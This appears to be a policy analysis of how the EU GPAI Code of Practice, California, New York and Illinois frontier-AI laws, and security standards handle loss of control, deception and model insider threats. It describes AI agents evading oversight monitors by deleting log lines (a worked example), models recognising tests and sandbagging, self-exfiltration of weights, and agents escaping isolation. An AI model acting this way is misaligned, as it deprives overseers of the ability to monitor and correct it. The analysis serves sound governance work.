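The provider also has to look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, which a provider might identify if many companion apps used its model.

The word "reliably" in the definition of loss of control sets a high standard, and a model that obeys nine shutdown orders out of ten does not meet it. The definition also covers three separate abilities, so engineers who can switch a model off but can't change its behaviour through retraining have lost part of their control over it.

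The Code lists ten groups of propensities as possible sources of risk. Some are familiar faults, such as making things up, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. Others are closer to what researchers mean by misalignment:

- misalignment with human intent or human values
- a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for instance to deceive people
- disregard for legal duties
- harmful resistance to having its goals changed, or seeking power
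- colluding with other AI systems
- failing to coordinate with other AI systems, or coming into conflict with them

The Code doesn't forbid these tendencies, but a provider that finds its model colluding with another model, for example, must take the finding into account and report it if it is relevant to a systemic risk.

To analyse each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how harm could occur, gathers outside evidence, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. These estimates can be numbers or words. The AI Office would find it hard to tell which model was riskier if one company reported a 1 to 3 percent chance of €10 million to €50 million in damage and another reported that harm was "unlikely" but would have a "high" impact.

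### How providers must test

The requirements for model evaluations are more exact. Results must be internally valid (accurate for the test itself), externally valid (a good guide to behaviour elsewhere) and reproducible by other researchers. A provider can show internal validity by using large enough samples, keeping test data out of training and repeating runs under different conditions. It can show external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from real use.

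Testers must try hard to bring out a model's full abilities and tendencies, which Samwald and colleagues call elicitation. A model might fail a hacking test only because it had too little time or the wrong tools. Testers must therefore be at least as good at getting results from the model as the people who might misuse it, and must give it the tools it is likely to have once in use. They must also use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test.

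Evaluation teams need adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal activity, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, a tester may be unable to find out whether a model that refuses to discuss weapons could explain how to make them.

Teams also need enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, so a provider could spend ten days on a familiar test if it could justify the choice.

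Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and know of no difference in its tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. This exception is less reliable for alignment than for capabilities, because a change in training could alter a model's tendencies without affecting its benchmark scores.

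A provider can also go without outside evaluators if it searches early and still can't appoint anyone qualified. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of an adequate search. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management. Their independence may be hard to judge if the provider pays for the work. In July 2026, the AI Office proposed a way to score evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Experts at the AI Office's workshop suggested clarifying the criteria for financial and management independence.

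### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Providers set their own limits. For each of the four risks, a provider must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justify how it will use them. It must define the tiers by capability and may add propensities or other measures. For loss of control, a tier might be "the model can copy itself to an outside server without human help".

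If a provider defines its tiers only by capabilities, a weak model that resists correction whenever it can could stay in the lowest tier. The provider must still take what it learned about the model's propensities into account in its final decision, but it doesn't have to set a limit on them.

The provider must also include a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people might get around. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. If a company believed that a model became dangerous once it could complete 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, it might set its limit at 55 percent or at 40.

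A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It can choose the safeguards, but they must be appropriate and robust enough to withstand attempts to defeat them. Examples include filtering training data, monitoring the model's output and releasing the model to vetted users first.

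A provider must have its Framework in place at least two weeks before it releases the model. It may change the Framework later, but it must log how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. CSET argued that setting tiers in advance prevents providers from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. This is only partly true, because a provider could still loosen a limit at that point if it reported the change.

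### The Model Report and the specification of intended behaviour

The provider must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The provider must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions they would no longer be. It must update the report if new evidence seriously weakens this explanation. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

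The report includes a specification of how the provider intends the model to behave. This covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt. An outsider needs to know what the provider intended to measure alignment. For example, if the specification says the model should always stop when an authorised operator tells it to, an evaluator can count how often it fails to stop.

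The provider writes the specification, and the Code doesn't say how often the model has to follow it. An evaluator would find it hard to measure how often a model follows a vague statement such as "the model should respect human oversight".

The report must also contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples will usually miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 2 percent of runs, there is only about a 10 percent chance that five samples will include an example. The AI Office can ask for more, but it would need about 150 for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Providers must also submit any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, so they can't rely on random sampling to leave out an unfavourable one.

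Providers have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticised this rule for significantly limiting public scrutiny.

### A worked example: a model that evades oversight in 2 percent of tests

An invented company, Alder, wants to release an agent that maintains software. It runs 2,000 test tasks while a second model monitors the agent's actions. In 40 runs, or 2 percent, the agent hides an action from the monitor, for example by deleting a line from a log. With this many runs, the true rate under test conditions is probably between 1.4 and 2.6 percent. If the agent behaved the same way in a million real tasks, it would evade oversight in about 20,000 of them.

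Alder can't treat this as an ordinary software bug and move on. It must assess loss of control, and the Code's definition of deception includes behaviour that achieves goals by evading oversight. Alder therefore has to work out how the evasion could lead to serious harm and include the result in its decision and its Model Report. But it makes many of the important choices itself:

| Question | What the Code requires | What Alder decides |
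|---|---|---|
| How serious is the risk? | An estimate of probability and severity | Whether to use numbers or words |
| Which tier is the model in? | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | Where the tiers start, and whether propensities count |
| How much room for error is enough? | An appropriate safety margin | Its size |
| Is 2 percent acceptable? | Criteria and a detailed justification | The answer, at least initially |
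| What should change if it isn't? | Appropriate and robust safeguards | Which safeguards to use |

Two companies could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence. Alder might add a second monitor that catches 95 percent of the actions the first misses. That would leave about 1,000 unnoticed evasions per million tasks, which Alder might accept if nearly all were trivial. A more cautious company might refuse to release any agent that evaded oversight in more than 0.1 percent of tests. Both might comply with the Code if they could justify their limits, although the AI Office could disagree.

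If Alder decides that the risk is too high, it might train the agent on examples of honest behaviour and test it again. If the agent completed 2,000 new runs without an evasion, the true rate under test conditions would probably be below 0.15 percent. But the training might have taught the agent to recognise the test rather than to be honest. Alder would have to describe such limitations in its report. The drafters give the example that training on bad behaviour can make later cases of it harder to identify.

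### Models that recognise tests

Evidence from current models supports this concern. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. A model that notices a test may behave as its testers hope, and differently from how it behaves with ordinary users.

A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, and this possibility can make results very uncertain. Suppose Alder's agent suspected a test in 95 percent of its first 2,000 runs, leaving 100 in which it didn't. If suspicion made no difference, only about two of the 40 evasions would fall in those 100 runs. If the agent never evaded when it suspected a test, all 40 would fall there, and its rate of evasion in ordinary use could be close to 40 percent.

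Alder could look for this pattern by reading the agent's chain of thought, but the agent may not write down every suspicion. The UK government's pre-release tests also indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that OpenAI found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model harder to monitor and released it anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. If a model can recognise alignment tests, the evidence that it is aligned may be unreliable.

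The Code partly accounts for the problem. It lists the ability to recognise an evaluation as a possible source of risk, and its definition of deception includes doing badly on purpose after detecting one. But the duty to minimise deception during tests depends on current methods. If the best methods don't work well, a provider can comply fully and still have weak evidence. The provider should then use a wider safety margin, though the Code doesn't specify how much wider.

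More realistic tests would help, since inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal that a situation is artificial. Evidence from real use also helps, but it may reveal a serious problem only after many people have started using the model. Providers must monitor their models after release. They must also give outside evaluators free access to the released version, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

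### Who signed and how company practices compare

Most leading Western developers, including xAI, have signed the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta refused, but the Code may still affect it because the Commission draws on the Code when assessing other ways of complying, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

When the Code came out in July 2025, company practices fell well short of it. AI Frontiers found that no company's safety framework comprehensively addressed all four risks. Anthropic's didn't address manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control. CSET cited assessments that found almost no companies had defined how much risk was acceptable and fewer than half of those reviewed had reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as bioterrorism.

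Those findings date from before the EU duties applied. In July 2026, OpenAI gave its own account of how its work on safety, security and transparency aligned with the Code, which Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. In October 2026, GovAI found that biological risk evaluations were still hard to compare because companies used different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also found less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users access on different terms from the general public.

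Comparisons are probably even harder for loss of control, where researchers agree less on what to measure. Outsiders also can't fully check compliance, because the complete Model Reports go to the AI Office and companies may publish only summaries.

### The criticism that companies mark their own work

Martino Lena argues that providers still partly define what compliance means and can present value judgements as technical choices. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious because it is more likely to overstate a dangerous ability than to miss one. A company that counted refusals as failures would make its model look safer, although the Code's rules on elicitation discourage this. Lena proposes that the regulator keep a public list of the points where companies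 make such choices, so that companies have to explain their choices in a comparable way.

The drafters have replied to this kind of criticism only indirectly. In *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they said the final version would not contain KPIs (key performance indicators, which measure how well a company meets a commitment) and they had strengthened the reporting duties instead. In their July 2025 statement, they referred to difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They also asked the Commission to review it regularly, perhaps every two years, and to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

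AI Frontiers offered a fuller defence of the freedom companies have, arguing that risk management for AI is too immature for regulators to set limits for every risk. It argued that future rules should work towards such limits, as in US aviation, where catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Nobody can yet estimate the chance of losing control of a model with comparable precision. But this doesn't explain why companies need so much freedom over simpler matters. The AI Office could ask every provider to run the same tests for evading oversight and report the results in the same format, without setting a pass mark.

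The Code also tries to separate responsibilities within each company. A provider can meet part of this requirement by putting an executive in charge of monitoring systemic risk, as long as that person isn't also responsible for research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for dividing these roles. Separating the roles makes a conflict of interest less direct, but the executive still works for the company.

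Outside evaluators are a stronger check, and the AI Office is considering how they could get more access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluation, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. These evaluators could study how a model behaves in everyday work, where there may be fewer signs that it is being tested, and might notice risks that the company had chosen not to examine.

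The AI Office has not decided how much access these evaluators should have or when a company could delay or redact their findings. For now, access depends largely on each company. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic didn't give the AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, but committed to embedded evaluators a few days later.

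## US state laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois also let developers set most of their own safety limits, but they legally require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain incidents to the state. No official approves the framework or the model before release.

California acted first, with the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, use almost the same definitions as SB 53.

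| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework must do | Describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" them | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after it has facts to reasonably believe that one occurred |
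| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

### Which companies and risks the laws cover

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new company with little revenue could therefore spend billions of dollars of investors' money on training and still not need a framework.

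Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. But only large developers face penalties for hiding an incident.

All three laws are built around "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

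- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The last item brings loss of human control into binding law, but only where the possible damage is enormous. A model that repeatedly ignored orders to stop would not count as a catastrophic risk if there were no prospect of harm on that scale. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the laws don't define loss of control.

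### What goes into a framework

A large developer has to explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and decides whether to release a model. It must also cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. As under the EU's Code, the developer doesn't have to set a limit on how often a model may deceive or disobey.

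There is no minimum standard for any of these subjects. A company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could arguably weaken a commitment, release a model the following week and explain the change afterwards.

With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security information if it describes what kind of material it removed and why.

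### Incidents a developer must report

The three laws list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

| Incident | What makes it reportable |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals model weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour |

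Under California's SB 53, loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, but a serious case without injuries may not be. For example, an agent might copy itself to outside servers, resist shutdown for a week and cause $900 million of damage without hurting anyone. This would not meet the definition of a loss-of-control incident, and the damage would be below the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. The developer would probably have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer. In September 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that amendments to the bill had narrowed some types of incident to those that cause harm.

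The rule on deception applies even if no one is injured, and it is probably the closest that binding US law comes to a duty to report misalignment. However, the model must deceive its developer, so an agent that lies only to a customer is not covered. The deception must also increase catastrophic risk. The company judges this first, so the state may never learn of an incident that the company considers minor.

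The exception for tests makes sense because companies that had to report every lie they provoked on purpose might stop looking for lies. Alder, the invented company in the EU example, would not have to report the 40 evasions it found in tests designed to reveal them. If the same agent hid its actions during an ordinary coding benchmark, the exception would probably not apply, but even then Alder would have to report the behaviour only if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

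In New York and Illinois, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it cannot easily delay its report by prolonging an investigation. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to dispute when the period began. All three states require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

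### Models that stay inside the company

A company must publish a report on each new model when it makes the model available to others. It could use a powerful model internally for a year, to write code or run experiments, without telling the public that the model exists.

Large developers must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the company can set that other schedule itself, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it. Developers must also report incidents involving internal models. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records laws, so outsiders will see mainly anonymised annual totals.

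The word "any" leaves a gap, because a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The company might still be breaching its framework, which must describe how it assesses internal use.

### Illinois's audits

From 2028, every large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, calls this the first such requirement in the United States. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York dropped audits from the final text of its law, though a 2026 bill in the New York State Senate would add outside checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks.

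The Illinois auditor will examine whether the developer has a framework that covers the required subjects, follows it, publishes the required reports and makes truthful statements about them. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and explain any material departures from the rules. The audit doesn't have to cover incident reporting, because that is in a different part of the law, and the auditor doesn't have to test a model.

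The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on the company's premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Competent auditors may be hard to find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discussed a separate proposal that includes third-party audits. It warned that there are no metrics for loss of control yet, and no ecosystem of certified assessors. An Illinois auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but may have no accepted way to judge whether the tests were good.

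### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored its framework. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from silencing or punishing staff who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell directors about the reports at least quarterly.

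The main whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of California's bill also covered contractors, but legislators removed them. An engineer on another team who sees a falsified test result has to rely on general employment law. Illinois has extended that law to protect any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the state's frontier model act.

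California protects employees who make disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. An employee who suffers retaliation for a protected disclosure can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

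### A worked example: a promise of "appropriate" tests

Suppose Alder's framework has one sentence on deception: "We will carry out appropriate tests for deceptive behaviour before each release." Only the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

If Alder ran none of the tests it had promised, the case would be simple, because each law penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework.

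If Alder ran 20 short tasks and found nothing, the attorney general would have to prove that 20 was not "appropriate". An agent that evades oversight in 2 percent of tasks has about a two-in-three chance of not doing so in any of 20 tasks, so an expert witness could call the test nearly useless. Alder would reply that the law sets no minimum. Internal emails might decide the case, for example if engineers had asked for 2,000 runs and managers had refused because they feared the result.

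If Alder ran 2,000 tasks, found 40 evasions and released the agent anyway, it would have kept this promise, which was only to test. None of the three laws sets a limit on risk, so the attorney general could not allege that the agent was too dangerous to release. The attorney general might have a case if Alder had said elsewhere in the framework that it would hold back a model with unresolved signs of deception.

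Alder's public statements would be easier to challenge. All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. If Alder announced that it had found no sign of deception, the attorney general could cite the 40 runs as evidence against it. The laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith, but this exception would not protect a company whose staff knew the statement was false. If Alder instead left the result out of its summary, it could argue that a deleted log line was unrelated to a risk to 50 lives.

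New York's attorney general could also argue that "appropriate tests" is not detailed enough, because the state requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject.

The case would be different if Alder's framework had used more exact wording. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, shows how a developer might write such a framework. It includes light, possibly automated tests each time effective compute (a measure of training that also counts better algorithms) doubles and after each phase of later training. If Alder had adopted that wording, the attorney general could compare the training log with the test log and count the missed tests.

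### How companies' frameworks treat loss of control

Some developers now have a document written for regulators as well as a broader safety policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies parts of the company's wider approach to specific legal obligations. It includes risk tiers for loss of control and a procedure for critical safety incidents.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's analysis for the Midas Project, which tracks such policies, found the framework much thinner than the voluntary policy. The framework defined tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also removed the voluntary policy's core commitment, which was to pause development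 if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

xAI gave a number. In August 2025 it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. Today a limit that clear would give California's attorney general a much better case than the word "appropriate" would.

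The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It concluded that these frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions.

### Whether the laws reward weak promises

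The main criticism of the three laws is that a company can comply easily by promising little. Gallagher argues that even an audit cannot fix this, since an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its own compliance framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California cannot verify whether companies keep their promises.

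Strict promises can also create problems. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the alternative was a costly slowdown. Karnofsky did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But a legal penalty for breaking a strict promise would add to the pressure, and companies usually measure their own models' capabilities.

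Defenders see the published framework as a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into accountability that people can evaluate, monitor and enforce. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents it as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher also cites, argues that the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to define the best standards.

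The reply is right about liability, at least for lies. The ban on false statements extends beyond the compliance framework, so a company could still be liable if its voluntary policy describes tests it knows it never ran. A sincere promise that the company later drops is different, because the statement was true when the company made it.

The argument that these laws help readers compare companies is weaker so far. Readers can see that one company gives a number and another writes "appropriate". Comparison should become easier from 2028, when Illinois will require machine-readable summaries from companies' framework assessments. But companies still choose their own tests, as in the EU, and a company that tests less will often have fewer bad results to report.

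Minimum tests would address this problem, but they are harder to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Illinois's act passed the House by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Some companies may now accept stricter rules. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted California's rules to go beyond reporting.

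New York could act without a new law, because its regulator may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. For instance, the regulator could ask all large developers to publish how many times they tested a model for deception, under what conditions, and how often the model deceived the testers.

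## Security requirements, including protection against the model itself

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to explain how they protect model weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. The companies choose which measures to use. Security standards and codes are more specific, and a few now address the possibility of an attack by the model itself.

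Rules on AI security can deal with three threats. Outsiders may attack a model or steal its weights. Someone may tamper with a model to change its behaviour, for instance by planting material in its training data. The model itself may copy its weights to another computer or sabotage the work it is doing.

A model that acts against its developer is plainly an alignment problem, while tampering and theft are less clearly so. But tampering has a similar result, because it leaves the developer with a model that doesn't do what the developer intended. Theft also weakens the developer's control, because a thief can remove the model's safeguards and the developer can't correct or switch off the stolen copy.

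A defence against one threat may not protect against another. A locked server room keeps thieves away from a model's weights, but it doesn't stop an AI agent that is already running inside and has a working password.

### From the UK's code to a European Standard

The European security standard, EN 304 223, grew out of the UK's voluntary code. The UK government based that code on guidelines for secure AI development, which its National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023 and 19 international partners endorsed. In a consultation, 80 percent of respondents supported the government's plans. Before adopting the standard, ETSI collected comments through the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries, according to its *A world first* (2026).

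The text hardly changed between the UK code and the standard. Both have 13 principles, and most provisions match almost word for word. The provision on developers sharing their log of prompt changes uses "may" in the UK code and "can" in the standard. The consultation widened support for the UK code but didn't make it noticeably stricter.

### What EN 304 223 requires and what it only recommends

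Many of the standard's subjects combine a requirement with a recommendation, and the recommendation is often the more demanding part.

| Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Analyse threats and manage the risks; do so again when a setting changes | Review regularly; cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning |
| Permissions | Give the AI system only the access to other systems that it needs | |
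| Environments | Keep dedicated, separated environments for development and tuning | |
| Hashes | Publish them for model components that others receive | |
| Public training data | Document its origin and use | Record at least the source and the date |
| Prompts | Keep an audit trail that includes how the developer manages prompts | Log changes to system prompts |
| Testing | Test security before release | Use independent testers; test again after major updates |
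| Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs; monitor internal states; watch for changes in behaviour |

The rule on permissions is probably the most useful against a misbehaving model, although ETSI didn't write it for that purpose. If an agent that sorts invoices can read one folder and send nothing, it can do little harm, whether an attacker has hijacked it or it has developed a bad tendency. An assessor can also check compliance fairly easily by listing the agent's access rights and asking why it needs each one.

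A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes, so a customer can confirm that a downloaded model is the one the developer released. But this check can't detect whether someone poisoned the model during training, because that happens before the hash is calculated.

An operator could comply with the monitoring rule by recording everything an agent does and never reading the records. It is also unclear whether developers must log changes to the system prompt. They "should" do so, but an assessor could argue that the required audit trail already covers these changes. This matters because one added sentence can change a model's behaviour for every user at once, and without a log investigators may not be able to tell what happened.

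Monitoring a model's internal states, meaning the activity inside it, could reveal problems that don't show in its output. ETSI recommends this only where it would help with security threats, which is understandable because researchers can't yet interpret this activity reliably. The case for making independent testers optional is weaker, since companies already hire them for other software. ETSI lets a developer test its own product and sets no pass mark. Operators may also consider cost and their "corporate risk tolerance" when they choose controls, so a company that tolerates a lot of risk could justify doing little.

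ETSI names only attacks by people, and no provision treats the model as a possible attacker. Developers and operators must, however, design systems to withstand "AI system failure", which might cover some misbehaviour by the model. The same committee also works on threats that arise from the use of AI, so it could address attacks by the model in a later version.

### The EU Code treats the model as a possible insider

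Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and the Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues sets out how signatories should meet this requirement. A provider first writes a "Security Goal", which names the attackers that its defences should stop. These must include outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Such groups already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company.

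Assessors can apply that definition by asking whether a hired team of that size could get in. A provider must also name any other attackers it expects. For a leading developer these probably include foreign intelligence services, but the Code doesn't define how capable such an attacker would be.

The measures cover the weights of unreleased models in particular. Providers must know where every copy is, encrypt the weights, limit who and what can access them, and restrict the interfaces through which they could leak. One way to restrict an interface is to limit how fast data can leave through it. If the weights take up 1 terabyte and the interface lets out 1 megabyte a second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Providers may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but they must justify the change in their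 Model Report.

The Code's definition of insider threats covers hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. One of its examples is a model exfiltrating its own weights. Signatories must protect against this and against sabotage by models.

Most of the listed measures against insiders still suit people better than models. Background checks, staff training and integrity tests do nothing to stop a model. Samwald and colleagues list sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach, as a measure against self-copying. They also list checks of training data for signs of tampering, as a measure against sabotage of training and use. Those checks could miss a model that writes slightly faulty code for its developer's safety tests, because the training data would be untouched.

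A sandbox should contain a model equally well whether it is hostile or confused, and engineers can test the sandbox without settling whether the model is aligned. But it has to withstand whatever the model inside it can do, and OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Isolation also prevents agents from doing much of the work that companies want from them, because that work requires access to outside systems.

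The security commitment has a broad exemption for any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The commitment also ends once the provider publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them.

This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free alternative, but it makes less sense for a model that works against its developer. Suppose a company uses an older model to write and check its code. Once a better model becomes available for download, this commitment no longer requires the company to protect itself against sabotage by the older one, even though the older model has the same access as before. The provider must still assess loss of control and apply safety measures under other parts of the Code, which reduces the risk.

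Security requirements can also make alignment harder to check, because outside evaluators need deep access to a model and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. The Code lets providers take this risk into account and run background checks on evaluators. A provider that wanted less scrutiny could use security as an excuse, so the AI Office would need to ask why a particular restriction was necessary.

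### China's backdoor checks and US guidance

The Chinese word *anquan*, in the title of GB/T 45654, means both safety and security. Besides tests of content, the standard has several clauses on security in the narrower sense. In these clauses, the Standardization Administration of China requires providers to audit their code and development tools regularly and fix weaknesses. Providers must also monitor user input for attacks and regularly inspect the model for backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present.

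Providers must also separate the environment where they train a model from the one where it answers users. They can use different machines or divide the same machines with software. The stated purpose is to prevent data leaks and improper access. Separation could also make it harder for a deployed model to interfere with the training of its successor, but the standard doesn't mention this. It also contains nothing like the EU Code's detailed rules on protecting model weights.

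The main US guidance on secure development is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a voluntary NIST profile that describes itself as "not a checklist". The profile gives high priority to protecting weights and training data from theft and unauthorised changes, and advises organisations to consider preventing all human access to weights.

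One of its recommendations, closely related to alignment, is that developers store reward models separately from the main model and its data. A reward model scores answers during training, and the main model learns to produce answers that score well. Anyone who altered the scores, or a model that gained access to them, could therefore change what the main model learns to do.

Booth and colleagues exclude the deployment and operation of AI systems, and their examples of threats involve attackers and configuration mistakes. In October 2026, NIST was still developing more detailed controls for assistants, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

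The same month, NIST, NSA and CISA addressed misbehaving agents directly in ten voluntary practices. These define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. This definition separates misbehaving agents from hijacked ones more clearly than the other texts do. Under the practices, organisations should also secure their monitoring systems, and check and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work.

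| Text | Attack or theft by outsiders | Tampering | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Covered | Covered | Not named, but limits on permissions help |
| EU Code of Practice | Covered, with a defined minimum attacker | Partly covered, through checks of training data | Covered |
| GB/T 45654 | Partly covered | Covered, through backdoor checks | Not named |
| NIST secure-development profile | Covered | Covered | Not named |
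| US practices on control incidents | Not the main subject | Not the main subject | Covered |

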